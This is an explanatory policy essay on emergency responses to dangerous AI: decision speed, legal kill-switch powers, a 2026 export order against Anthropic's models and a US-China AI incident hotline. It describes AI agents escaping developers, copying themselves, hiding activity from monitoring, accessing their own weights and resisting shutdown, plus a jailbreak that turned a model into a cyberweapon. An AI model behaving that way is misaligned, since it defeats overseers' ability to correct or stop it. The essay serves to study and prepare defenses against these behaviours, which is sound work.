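The best-known research on fast decisions by experts comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. In the 1980s, he and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires. To the researchers' surprise, the commanders rarely compared options. A commander usually recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that suited it and imagined how it would play out. He gave the order if he saw no serious problem, and otherwise adjusted the plan or tried another. Klein called this *recognition-primed decision-making*.

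This suggests that experience can speed up the choosing stage, which no capacity directly shortened in the earlier example. But the commanders had typically spent many years fighting fires. Klein's interviews recorded how experienced people said they made decisions, and didn't measure how much faster a few days of training would make someone else.

Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who was much more sceptical of expert intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper that it is trustworthy only if the situations are regular enough to learn from and people have had plenty of practice with good feedback. Fires meet both conditions fairly well, since a commander sees many of them and soon learns whether an order worked. Nobody has had to stop a rogue AI that was taking over factories, and officials might not learn for months whether their response had been right.

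Experience could even slow a government down by making the wrong explanation seem obvious. An official who has spent 20 years investigating foreign hackers would probably attribute the attack in RAND's exercise to a foreign state. The official might then quickly and confidently prepare for a conflict with China while the agents continued to spread.

Still, parts of an unprecedented emergency can be familiar. Staff can practise reading an agent's logs, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating a data centre and explaining uncertain evidence to a minister. Rehearsals are less help in deciding whether to shut down a large part of the economy. They can acquaint officials with the arguments on each side, but they can't provide the long record of similar cases that Klein's commanders had.

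### How capacity decays

A government can pay for specialists and still find, when it needs them, that they have left or are out of practice at working together. At the American centre, for example, Chris Fall became director after Burns was removed in April 2026, then resigned in July. The head of the centre's parent institute took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent director in November. Any officials who had rehearsed with Fall in June would have had to start again with someone else a month later.

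Routines lapsed too. In May, the Commerce Department removed from its website the details of the centre's testing agreements with three developers. In June, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Testing continued, according to Transformer, so the centre may have kept most of its technical skill. But outsiders can no longer check its work for mistakes, and officials elsewhere have fewer chances to learn what the centre can do.

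Even ordinary turnover gradually removes the people who took part in a rehearsal. If a quarter of them leave each year, 56% remain after two years and 42% after three, so a government that rehearses every three years would begin each exercise with mostly new people. Written plans and contact lists remain when staff leave, but they are useful only if somebody keeps them up to date.

The loss could cancel much of the benefit of other preparations. If the prepared government in the earlier example assessed and convened as slowly as the unprepared one, it would need 15.5 days instead of 10, even if it kept its reporting duties and legal powers.

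Money alone wouldn't prevent this, but a secure legal status would help. The bill before Congress, which a House committee approved unanimously, would raise the centre's budget to $20 million and write the centre and its tasks into law. An administration would then find it harder to abolish the centre, and experts might be more willing to join an office they expected to survive. The law still couldn't make a president listen to the centre's advice.

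People keep a skill most reliably by using it in ordinary work. Staff who regularly test new models already know how to get access, whom to call at each developer and how the models normally behave. The extra experts that Winter and Bullock want governments to hire may get bored and leave if they have too little to do. Routine testing gives them a reason to stay, but they need enough slack in their schedules to set it aside in an emergency.

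Small incidents could provide more practice. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents may become normal as companies connect unpredictable agents to already complicated systems. He cites agents that have leaked sensitive information or deleted a company's code. If specialists investigated such cases every week, they would get some of the regular feedback that makes fire commanders' intuition useful.

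In most small incidents, the developer can switch the agent off, and the agent doesn't resist. Staff who have seen a hundred of these might expect the next one to end the same way. Some rehearsals should therefore include an agent that hides its activity or has already copied itself elsewhere, so that staff also practise noticing when a familiar response isn't working.

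## What do legal powers prepared in advance add, and how can they be abused?

Specialists can advise a government to shut down a dangerous model, but somebody needs the legal power to order the shutdown. Officials who have that power before an emergency can act sooner, but they can also use it when there is no emergency, or against a company they dislike.

### Powers, drafts and definitions

A government can prepare the law in three ways, and each removes a different delay.

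A *standing power* is a legal power already in force that lets a named official give certain orders under certain conditions. The official doesn't have to wait for a legislature to act, but still has to show that the conditions hold, and lawyers may argue about that for days.

A *draft bill* is a text that officials have written but no legislature has passed, like the pandemic bill that Britain had ready before COVID-19. Having one ready saves drafting time, but the legislature still has to vote. In April 2008, two US Treasury officials wrote a plan called "Break the Glass" for rescuing the banks if the financial crisis got worse. It did, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal. The House of Representatives voted down a version of it on 29 September, and Congress passed a much longer one on 3 October. Thirteen days is very fast for a $700 billion law, but some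 intervention windows are shorter.

An *updatable definition*, which Winter and Bullock recommend, lets an agency change which models or companies a law covers without a new bill. It saves time mostly before an emergency, because American agencies usually have to publish a proposed change and invite comments before adopting it. They can skip this step for good cause, but a company may then challenge the change in court.

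The draft bill is the hardest of these to abuse because it grants no power until it is passed. The standing power is the fastest to use, but also the easiest to abuse.

### What officials can already order

No American law gives the president a clear power to halt a dangerous AI model, but the Defense Production Act of 1950 grants some related powers. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies put government defence orders ahead of others. Officials can also use it to demand information from industry, as the Commerce Department tried to do with its abandoned reporting rule. A president could plausibly use the act to get computing power or a developer's help in an emergency. Using it to stop a model would be harder to justify, because Congress wrote the act to get things produced.

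The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is better suited to stopping things. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the act forbids controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and a model that escapes from a developer in California may not count as a foreign threat.

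The European Commission has more specific powers. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can test the model if these aren't enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. If the test raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability or make the developer withdraw it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

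The Commission has to consult a board of national representatives before testing a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands changes. The Act sets no time limit for these steps. This procedure suits a model that becomes more dangerous over months. The power to restrict or withdraw a model also applies only to the European market, so it wouldn't stop an American developer from using the model in-house.

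Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 doesn't mention AI but goes much further. It applies to events that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including through the loss of energy, money or communications. Ministers can then make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, such as confiscating or destroying property. They can act before the damage happens, but only if the need is urgent and ordinary law would be too slow or too weak. A minister could probably use the Act to close a British data centre if a rogue AI threatened the power supply, but it would be little use against a model running in another country.

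China's national emergency system already covers AI incidents. The country's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Providers of public AI services must also register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

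This means Chinese officials already have a routine and a relationship with developers. But Zhang and colleagues find that the current measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to also require tests for catastrophic risks and plans for what developers will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Without such tests, officials with the power to stop a dangerous model might not know that they should use it.

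### Eighteen days in June

A US licence requirement has already led a company to take frontier models offline. On 12 June 2026, a Commerce Department letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. The models were Mythos 5, which was available to selected users, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. Anthropic said it couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

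The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that made Fable usable as a cyberweapon. According to Sacks, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only after the company refused.

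Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. The company said that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, all already known, which other public models could also find. It also said that it had received no written details of the government's concern. The accounts conflict on a technical question that independent testers could have examined.

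Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global reports that he credited such assessments to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But Transformer reports that the centre had only a marginal role in the decision. If both reports are right, officials had a technical assessment but didn't rely on it much.

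| Days after the order | Date | What happened |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | 12 June | Anthropic receives the letter and disables both models |
| 11 | 23 June | A customer with employees in Canada sues the government |
| 14 | 26 June | Commerce lets selected partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, use Mythos 5 |
| 18 | 30 June | Commerce withdraws the remaining controls |

Commerce could act quickly because it already had a suitable tool, the "is informed" letter. With this letter, the department can require one company to get a licence for particular exports, starting immediately, without going through the usual process of making a rule. Rozenshtein notes that Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

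The letter cited two legal provisions, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence if an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government some grounds for concern about those services, but it knows of no earlier case in which Commerce used these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

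Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone use a model remotely counts as an export, since the user gets answers but never receives the weights. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

The government could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude finished software, even though experts can sometimes work out the original code from it. Rozenshtein finds the government's case at least plausible, since answers that help with a cyberattack might themselves count as controlled technology. Commerce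 withdrew the order a week after the customer sued, so a court had little time to rule.

### What the government lacked

The order took effect within hours. The unprepared government in the earlier example needed four days to find legal authority and three more to carry out its decision. American officials, at least, can act much faster if they are willing to stretch an existing law and the company obeys.

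The order was poorly suited to the risk. If the jailbreak was dangerous, Americans could misuse it too, but the order didn't restrict them. It did restrict Anthropic's foreign employees, who might have been needed to repair the safeguards, and Commerce took two weeks to exempt them even for Mythos. The public lost access only because Anthropic couldn't apply the order as written.

Export law would have been even less suited to handling a loss of control. American employees could lawfully have kept running the models in-house, including for AI research. Export law also does not help against a model that has copied itself to other computers in the United States.

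Officials did have the beginnings of a routine. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary cooperation with developers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other partners, and that the order expressly didn't authorise compulsory licensing. Agencies still had to work out the details. A finished routine might have included an agreed test of a jailbreak's severity and a few milder measures, such as disabling the model's cybersecurity functions while the company fixed the flaw.

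The parties developed some of this while the models were offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying he was withdrawing the controls based on the bureau's evaluation of the remaining risks. But the commitments Bove describes mostly concern future models, so it is hard to tell how much the decision reflected a reduced danger from these two models rather than the two sides having settled their dispute.

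### The powers Congress is considering

Several bills would replace this kind of improvisation with a power designed for AI. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict or shut down an AI system after a "covered incident". These incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include warning signs that need not involve harm, such as an AI system concealing its actions from monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

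The bill would make it faster both to find the authority for an order and to carry it out. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off particular users or shut the whole system down. They would also have to preserve the weights and the system's records, so that investigators could work out what had happened. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, a far stronger incentive to comply than the fines in the state reporting laws.

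The bill's coverage has some large gaps. It applies to companies that offer their systems to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside such a test, with a model OpenAI hadn't released. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year, so it might be able to cover unreleased models. But it couldn't change the definition of an incident, and a developer could still argue that trouble that started in a test didn't count.

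The FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, suits a fast takeoff better. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could stop a company from using a dangerous model for its own AI research before anyone was hurt. But the condition is vague enough for a hostile secretary to claim that almost any powerful model met it.

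The American AI Security Act would move the decision earlier. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model before release, and the agency would have 30 days to examine it, which could be extended by another 30. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, by contrast, an order stands if a company asks the department to reconsider it and the department doesn't answer. That makes sense, because a company can usually survive a few extra days offline, while an emergency order that lapsed because an official was busy could be disastrous.

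A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is closer to a fixed response. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public.

None of these bills was law at the end of November 2026. Lieu wanted his bill passed before the new Congress met in January, when Democrats would control both houses and Trump would still be president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might advance it without Obernolte. The most likely obstacle is the bill's treatment of state laws, which the original version would have largely overridden.

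### Anthropic and the Department of War

The June order came during a longer dispute. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Bove reports that the designation followed the company's refusal to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

The department has a reasonable interest in not depending on a supplier that can restrict how it uses a weapon or an intelligence tool, because elected governments, not companies, are supposed to decide how a country defends itself. But the department could have protected that interest by buying from another supplier. Supply-chain powers are mainly meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might spy on or sabotage military systems, which is a different problem from a company openly refusing to allow certain uses. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic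 was still fighting it in court in June.

When the export order arrived, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The order may not have been a punishment, since the jailbreak may have been a genuine worry and apparently came to light through an Anthropic investor. But part of the government had a grudge against Anthropic, and Commerce gave no standard outsiders could use to judge whether the order was justified.

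A prepared power can be dangerous even if Congress grants it for a good reason. An official who wants to punish a company can declare that the condition for using the power has been met, without having to invent a legal basis. This is especially easy with AI because the evidence may be secret and experts may disagree about what it means.

Officials may not even need to give an order. On the day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these partners as vetted. OpenAI called the limit a short-term step and the best route to a wider release. It may have agreed with the government's concerns, but it had also just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight. When a company complies with a request, there is no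 order to appeal, so courts and legislators may never review what happened.

### Consent and concentrated power

The public has little say in a decision that officials make within hours. Anthropic says hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and most of them learned of the order only when the model stopped working. Users outside the United States couldn't vote for the government that cut them off. Passing a law beforehand provides some public consent, since legislators can debate when officials should have the power. But a debate about rogue AI doesn't provide consent to use the same power in a commercial or political dispute.

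Emergency powers also tend to last, because officials who hold a useful power can nearly always find a continuing danger to justify keeping it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. It is still the basis for some American sanctions.

AI adds a more serious problem, because the power to shut down a model is close to the power to decide who may use it. After 26 June, more than 100 American companies and federal agencies could use Mythos while the rest of the world couldn't. That arrangement lasted four days and mainly served to protect important computer systems. In a fast takeoff, the government might keep the strongest system for itself and use it to spy on opponents, break into their computers or plan how to stay in office. The government might no longer need its emergency powers by the time they expired.

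This is the strongest argument for leaving out wider emergency powers, as Winter and Bullock do in their proposal. They acknowledge that even flexible rules can give unaccountable officials a worrying amount of authority. They would limit what legislators delegate and keep agencies answerable to Congress and the White House. If the White House itself is abusing the power, oversight falls to Congress and the courts.

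Leaving out emergency powers also does harm, because it slows the response. Suppose the prepared government in the earlier example has everything except legal powers, so that finding authority takes 4 days instead of half a day and the whole response takes 13.5 days instead of 10. With a window of anywhere from a day to a year, as before, the government would be late 44% of the time instead of 39%. In the example of strict and light rules, dangerous AI under light rules causes a loss of 100 units, so those 5 percentage points amount to an expected loss of 5 units. If abuse of the power would also cause a loss of 100 units, the power would not be worth having once the chance of abuse rose slightly above 5%.

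But if the government had to wait 60 days for a new law, it would take 69.5 days to respond and would be late 72% of the time. The power would then be worth 33 units, and worth having unless the chance of abuse was above 33%. So the case for a standing power depends heavily on what officials could do without one. The June order suggests that they can cut off public access to a model in hours. The 60-day figure may be more realistic for stopping research inside a company, because existing American law is much weaker there.

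### Safeguards and their cost in time

A safeguard that applies after the order costs no time in the emergency, whereas one that applies before it lengthens the response.

| Safeguard | Delay before the order takes effect | Main weakness in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | None if the case clearly fits; possibly days of argument if not | May exclude the emergency that happens |
| Automatic expiry | None | The holder may do lasting damage first |
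| Confirmation by the legislature afterwards | None | Frightened legislators may approve anything |
| Approval by the legislature beforehand | Days or weeks | May use up the window |
| Court review afterwards | None | The ruling may come too late |
| Approval by a judge beforehand | Hours, with a judge on call | The judge may hear only the government's side |
| AI systems that refuse illegal orders | None for orders that are clearly lawful | The system may misjudge the law |

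Legislators can best narrow emergency powers by limiting what officials can do instead of trying to predict the emergency. A law might let officials pause a model and preserve its weights but forbid them to take a copy, use the model themselves or choose who keeps access. These limits would have blocked some of the worst abuses. They would also rule out some useful measures, such as giving the model only to companies that defend power grids, as Commerce did in June. Officials would have to ask Congress separately for the authority to do that.

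Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations take effect at once, but ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. Under the seven-day rule, somebody would have had to defend the June order in public within about a week. The *AI Kill Switch Act* has nothing comparable. It requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline for it, and orders made under it have no expiry date.

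American legislators couldn't copy the British rule that lets a parliament reject an order. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without sending a bill to the president. So Congress usually needs enough votes to override a veto if it wants to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. A power that lapses after, say, 14 days unless Congress passes a law to extend it would avoid this problem, because the president would need Congress's help to keep the power. But Congress might fail to act in time during a real emergency. A shorter automatic extension, such as one more week, would reduce that risk.

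Confirmation also achieves little if legislators know only what the executive tells them. In November, House members from both parties launched a caucus that plans to assess AI incidents through its own contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies. It could give Congress a second opinion during those 14 days, if companies and officials will talk to it.

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, so the request doesn't slow the response. The developer can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Courts can move quickly if the law requires it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court, so a company could win its case months after losing its customers.

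American surveillance law is a better model. In an emergency the Attorney General can authorise spying on a suspected foreign agent at once, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would make the government show a judge its evidence within a week, even if the developer was too intimidated to sue. Judges would need technical advisers with security clearances, whom the government would have to appoint before the emergency. Some judges would probably still defer to officials who warned of a catastrophe.

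The newest idea is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. A president who wanted to spy on opponents would normally need many people to help, and some of them might resign or tell the press. If AI systems did the work, that check would disappear unless the systems refused. Refusal takes seconds and doesn't depend on a court or a legislature. But the government could demand a version without this restriction, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests it might punish a company for saying no.

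An AI system would also have trouble judging hard cases. Experienced lawyers disagreed about whether the June order was legal, and a system that refused every doubtful order could delay a proper response. It would be safer to limit refusals to flagrant abuses, such as helping to cancel an election. The system should never resist being switched off, even if it concludes that the shutdown order is unlawful. Officials couldn't easily tell an AI resisting shutdown on principle from one escaping control. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, interference with a lawful shutdown would also be grounds for an emergency order.

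## Would a crisis hotline between the United States and China work in time?

A government's legal powers mostly stop at its border, so an American official who can shut down a data centre in Ohio can't shut one down in Guangdong. If an AI agent escapes from a developer in California and copies itself to computers in China, Washington needs to get Beijing's help and convince it that the agent is not an American attack. A crisis hotline is meant to let Washington do both quickly. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set one up for AI incidents, but by 20 November they had not published any rules for operating it.

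### What officials could use the line for

The most valuable message to send over a hotline might be that an intrusion wasn't deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other of this if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. Players in RAND's exercise with rogue agents struggled with the same question, and those who suspected China was responsible wanted a forceful response.

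Officials could also pass on technical facts, such as the network addresses the agents are using, the passwords they have stolen and how to recognise their traffic. The other government's specialists would then have less to work out themselves. Officials could also ask the other government for help, most obviously to switch off particular servers.

A hotline can be as useful for asking questions as for giving warnings. OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, American officials couldn't have admitted responsibility any sooner, because they wouldn't have known that OpenAI's agents were involved. But Chinese officials could have called on the first day to describe the attack, and the Americans could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs.

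A hotline can't stop an AI system, and neither side can make the other answer or believe what it hears. A line between two capitals also does little for a third country where the AI agents are running. And a system that can break into government networks might block the line or forge messages on it. The Moscow–Washington link of 1963 used encryption keys that each side delivered through its embassy. Delivering keys this way would still be a sensible precaution, because software can now imitate a familiar voice on the telephone.

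### From Manhattan to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in May 2026, and their officials planned talks for September, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out chip export controls, one of the two countries' main disputes over AI.

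Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the leaders agreed to set up the channel and a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
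| Its status | Established | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the White House was probably not limiting the channel to systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but kept its own. The difference is harmless in a press release, but in operating rules it could start an argument about whether the channel covers ordinary AI agents. The negotiators could avoid this by listing the events the channel covers.

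In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said that either side should be able to use the channel to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would work when a government knows that its own country's model is responsible. It's not clear that a victim could also use the channel to ask whose model it is, which would have been faster in the Hugging Face case.

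Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When a reporter asked what those would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

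The leaders left the details to their officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November and that the two countries would prepare for it through their trade talks. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those talks, had also chaired the first round of the dialogue in September. Before 27 November, neither government had said publicly what counts as an incident, who would answer the hotline or how companies' reports would reach it.

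The United States and the Soviet Union took 71 days to put their hotline into service after signing the agreement for it in June 1963, so two months without rules isn't unusually slow. But that agreement already specified the cable route, the equipment and the language each side would write in.

### Calls that got through and calls that didn't

Moscow and Washington had good reason to set up their hotline quickly. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach officials in Washington in full. The hotline used teleprinters rather than telephones so that leaders would have a written text to translate and think about, and operators tested it every hour.

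The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the Moscow-Washington hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the morning that war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson replied within about an hour. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, later recalled that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and that he had to get somebody to connect it to the White House that morning. Operators had tested the cable every hour for nearly four years, but apparently not the connection from the Pentagon to the White House.

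Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft toward it. Johnson used the link to tell Kosygin that the planes were only going to investigate. This is a close precedent for telling a rival that an alarming movement isn't an attack, although Soviet officers could check Johnson's claim by watching where the planes went, and a similar claim about software would be harder to check. On 10 June Kosygin also used the link to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop fighting, and Johnson responded by moving warships closer to Syria.

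The American record with China is much worse. The two governments have had a line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. But after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Jiang Zemin didn't take a call from President Clinton for about six days.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador couldn't get Chinese officials to take his calls, and it was about 12 hours before one met him. These were ordinary calls to ministries, and President Bush didn't use the presidential line, so the case provides little evidence about how well that line would work.

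The 2023 case is a clearer failure. Soon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon on 4 February, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused and later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

| Event | What officials tried | Time until contact | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Diplomatic cable | About 12 hours for one letter | Sending, decoding and translating |
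| Six-Day War, 1967 | Moscow–Washington link | About an hour for a reply | Connecting the White House, translating and drafting |
| Belgrade, 1999 | Call between presidents | About 6 days | Jiang declined to talk |
| Hainan, 2001 | Calls to ministries | About 12 hours | Officials didn't answer |
| Balloon, 2023 | Secure call between defence ministers | Over 14 months | China refused |

After the balloon incident, China refused to use the one channel designed to be fast, but it didn't cut off all contact. The two countries' top diplomats met two weeks after the incident.

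Slow equipment explains the delay in 1962 but not China's silence. A common explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials can't say anything in a crisis until the top leadership has agreed on a position, and that answering early might look like accepting the American version of events. Some Chinese strategists also suspect that crisis lines mainly make it safer for American forces to operate close to China. They could object to an AI line for a similar reason if they thought it would let American companies be careless.

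Still, an AI accident may be easier to talk about than a collision or a balloon. The caller would often be the government with something to explain, and the other government would have an obvious reason to listen. But if China were the victim and its leaders were angry, they might not answer, judging by past crises.

### How much time the line itself saves

Suppose agents from an American company have broken into a Chinese power company. The table compares three ways of getting the news to Beijing, using invented times in hours. In the middle column, the two governments have connected a line but have no agreement about how to use it.

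| Stage | Ordinary diplomacy | Line only | Line with rules and staff |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The company notices and tells its government | 72 | 72 | 24 |
| Officials decide whether to tell the other side | 24 | 24 | 3 |
| The message reaches someone who can act on it | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| The recipient checks the claim | 24 | 24 | 8 |
| **Total** | **132** | **121** | **36** |

The hotline alone saves 11 of the 132 hours, or about 8%. The rules and staff save another 85 hours. If Chinese leaders would retaliate against a suspected attack after two days, the explanation reaches them in time only in the last column. The middle column is also an optimistic estimate, since it depends on somebody answering the hotline.

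### What would make it fast

An agreed list of triggers would let officials skip most of the argument about whether to call. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

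Chan's version would produce fewer calls, and each would be harder to ignore. But it would leave out an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face unless the damage was severe, and by the time damage is severe enough to cut a hospital's power, the affected country's government may already suspect an attack. Triolo's version is better for early warning. Neither would cover a model that deceives its developer inside the company, which could be the most important warning sign in a fast takeoff.

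The two sides could use both thresholds by sending different messages to different people. The United States and Russia designed a similar system for cyber incidents in 2013, with one channel for technical teams, another for formal notifications and a telephone line between senior officials. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Engineers can handle less urgent incidents, such as an AI agent probing a shopping site.

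Someone also has to be awake to answer the message. In winter Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington, so the two capitals' working days don't overlap. When American officials start work at nine in the morning, it is ten at night in China. If nobody covered nights and weekends, a message sent from Washington at nine on a Friday morning would wait 59 hours for Beijing's offices to open on Monday.

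Duty officers should have the authority to confirm receipt of a message, question developers and send a standard set of technical facts without first asking a minister. They would still need permission to admit fault or promise a shutdown. This authority might have helped in 2001, when the first useful reply could have simply confirmed that the American crew was alive.

The dialogue's leaders, Bessent and He, are an odd choice for this work because they are mainly responsible for economic policy. Neither the US Treasury nor a trade delegation is an obvious place for a 24-hour technical desk. Tying the channel to trade talks is also risky, because if the trade truce collapses, negotiators may stop answering calls about AI too. Mint reports that the truce was due to expire on 10 November before the two sides extended it by two months.

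Military lines won't necessarily fill the gap. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a planned memorandum on military crisis communication separately from the AI channel, and Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that a working group on the subject met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. If an AI agent enters a military network, officials will need to know which line to use. Otherwise the two defence ministries may be discussing the intrusion as an attack while the AI desks treat it as an accident.

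Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. The staff would have to understand an agent's logs and explain them in both English and Chinese. Few people in government can do both, since even AI specialists are scarce there. A glossary and a standard form would help. A translator who renders "the agent is contained" as "the agent is eliminated" could lead the other side to reconnect its systems too soon.

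Regular tests would show whether all this works, if they cover more than the connection. A good monthly test would start at three in the morning with a fictional report from a developer and end when a named official in the other capital confirms an action. The two sides should record how long each stage takes. Such a test would probably have revealed before 1967 that the connection to the White House was missing.

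A hotline is useful only if the government has information to send. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic systems that require major companies to report serious incidents. American reports currently go to state offices that have no duty to inform the federal government, and China's measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. A developer might therefore report an incident on time without the warning reaching the official who has access to the hotline.

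### Whether to believe the message

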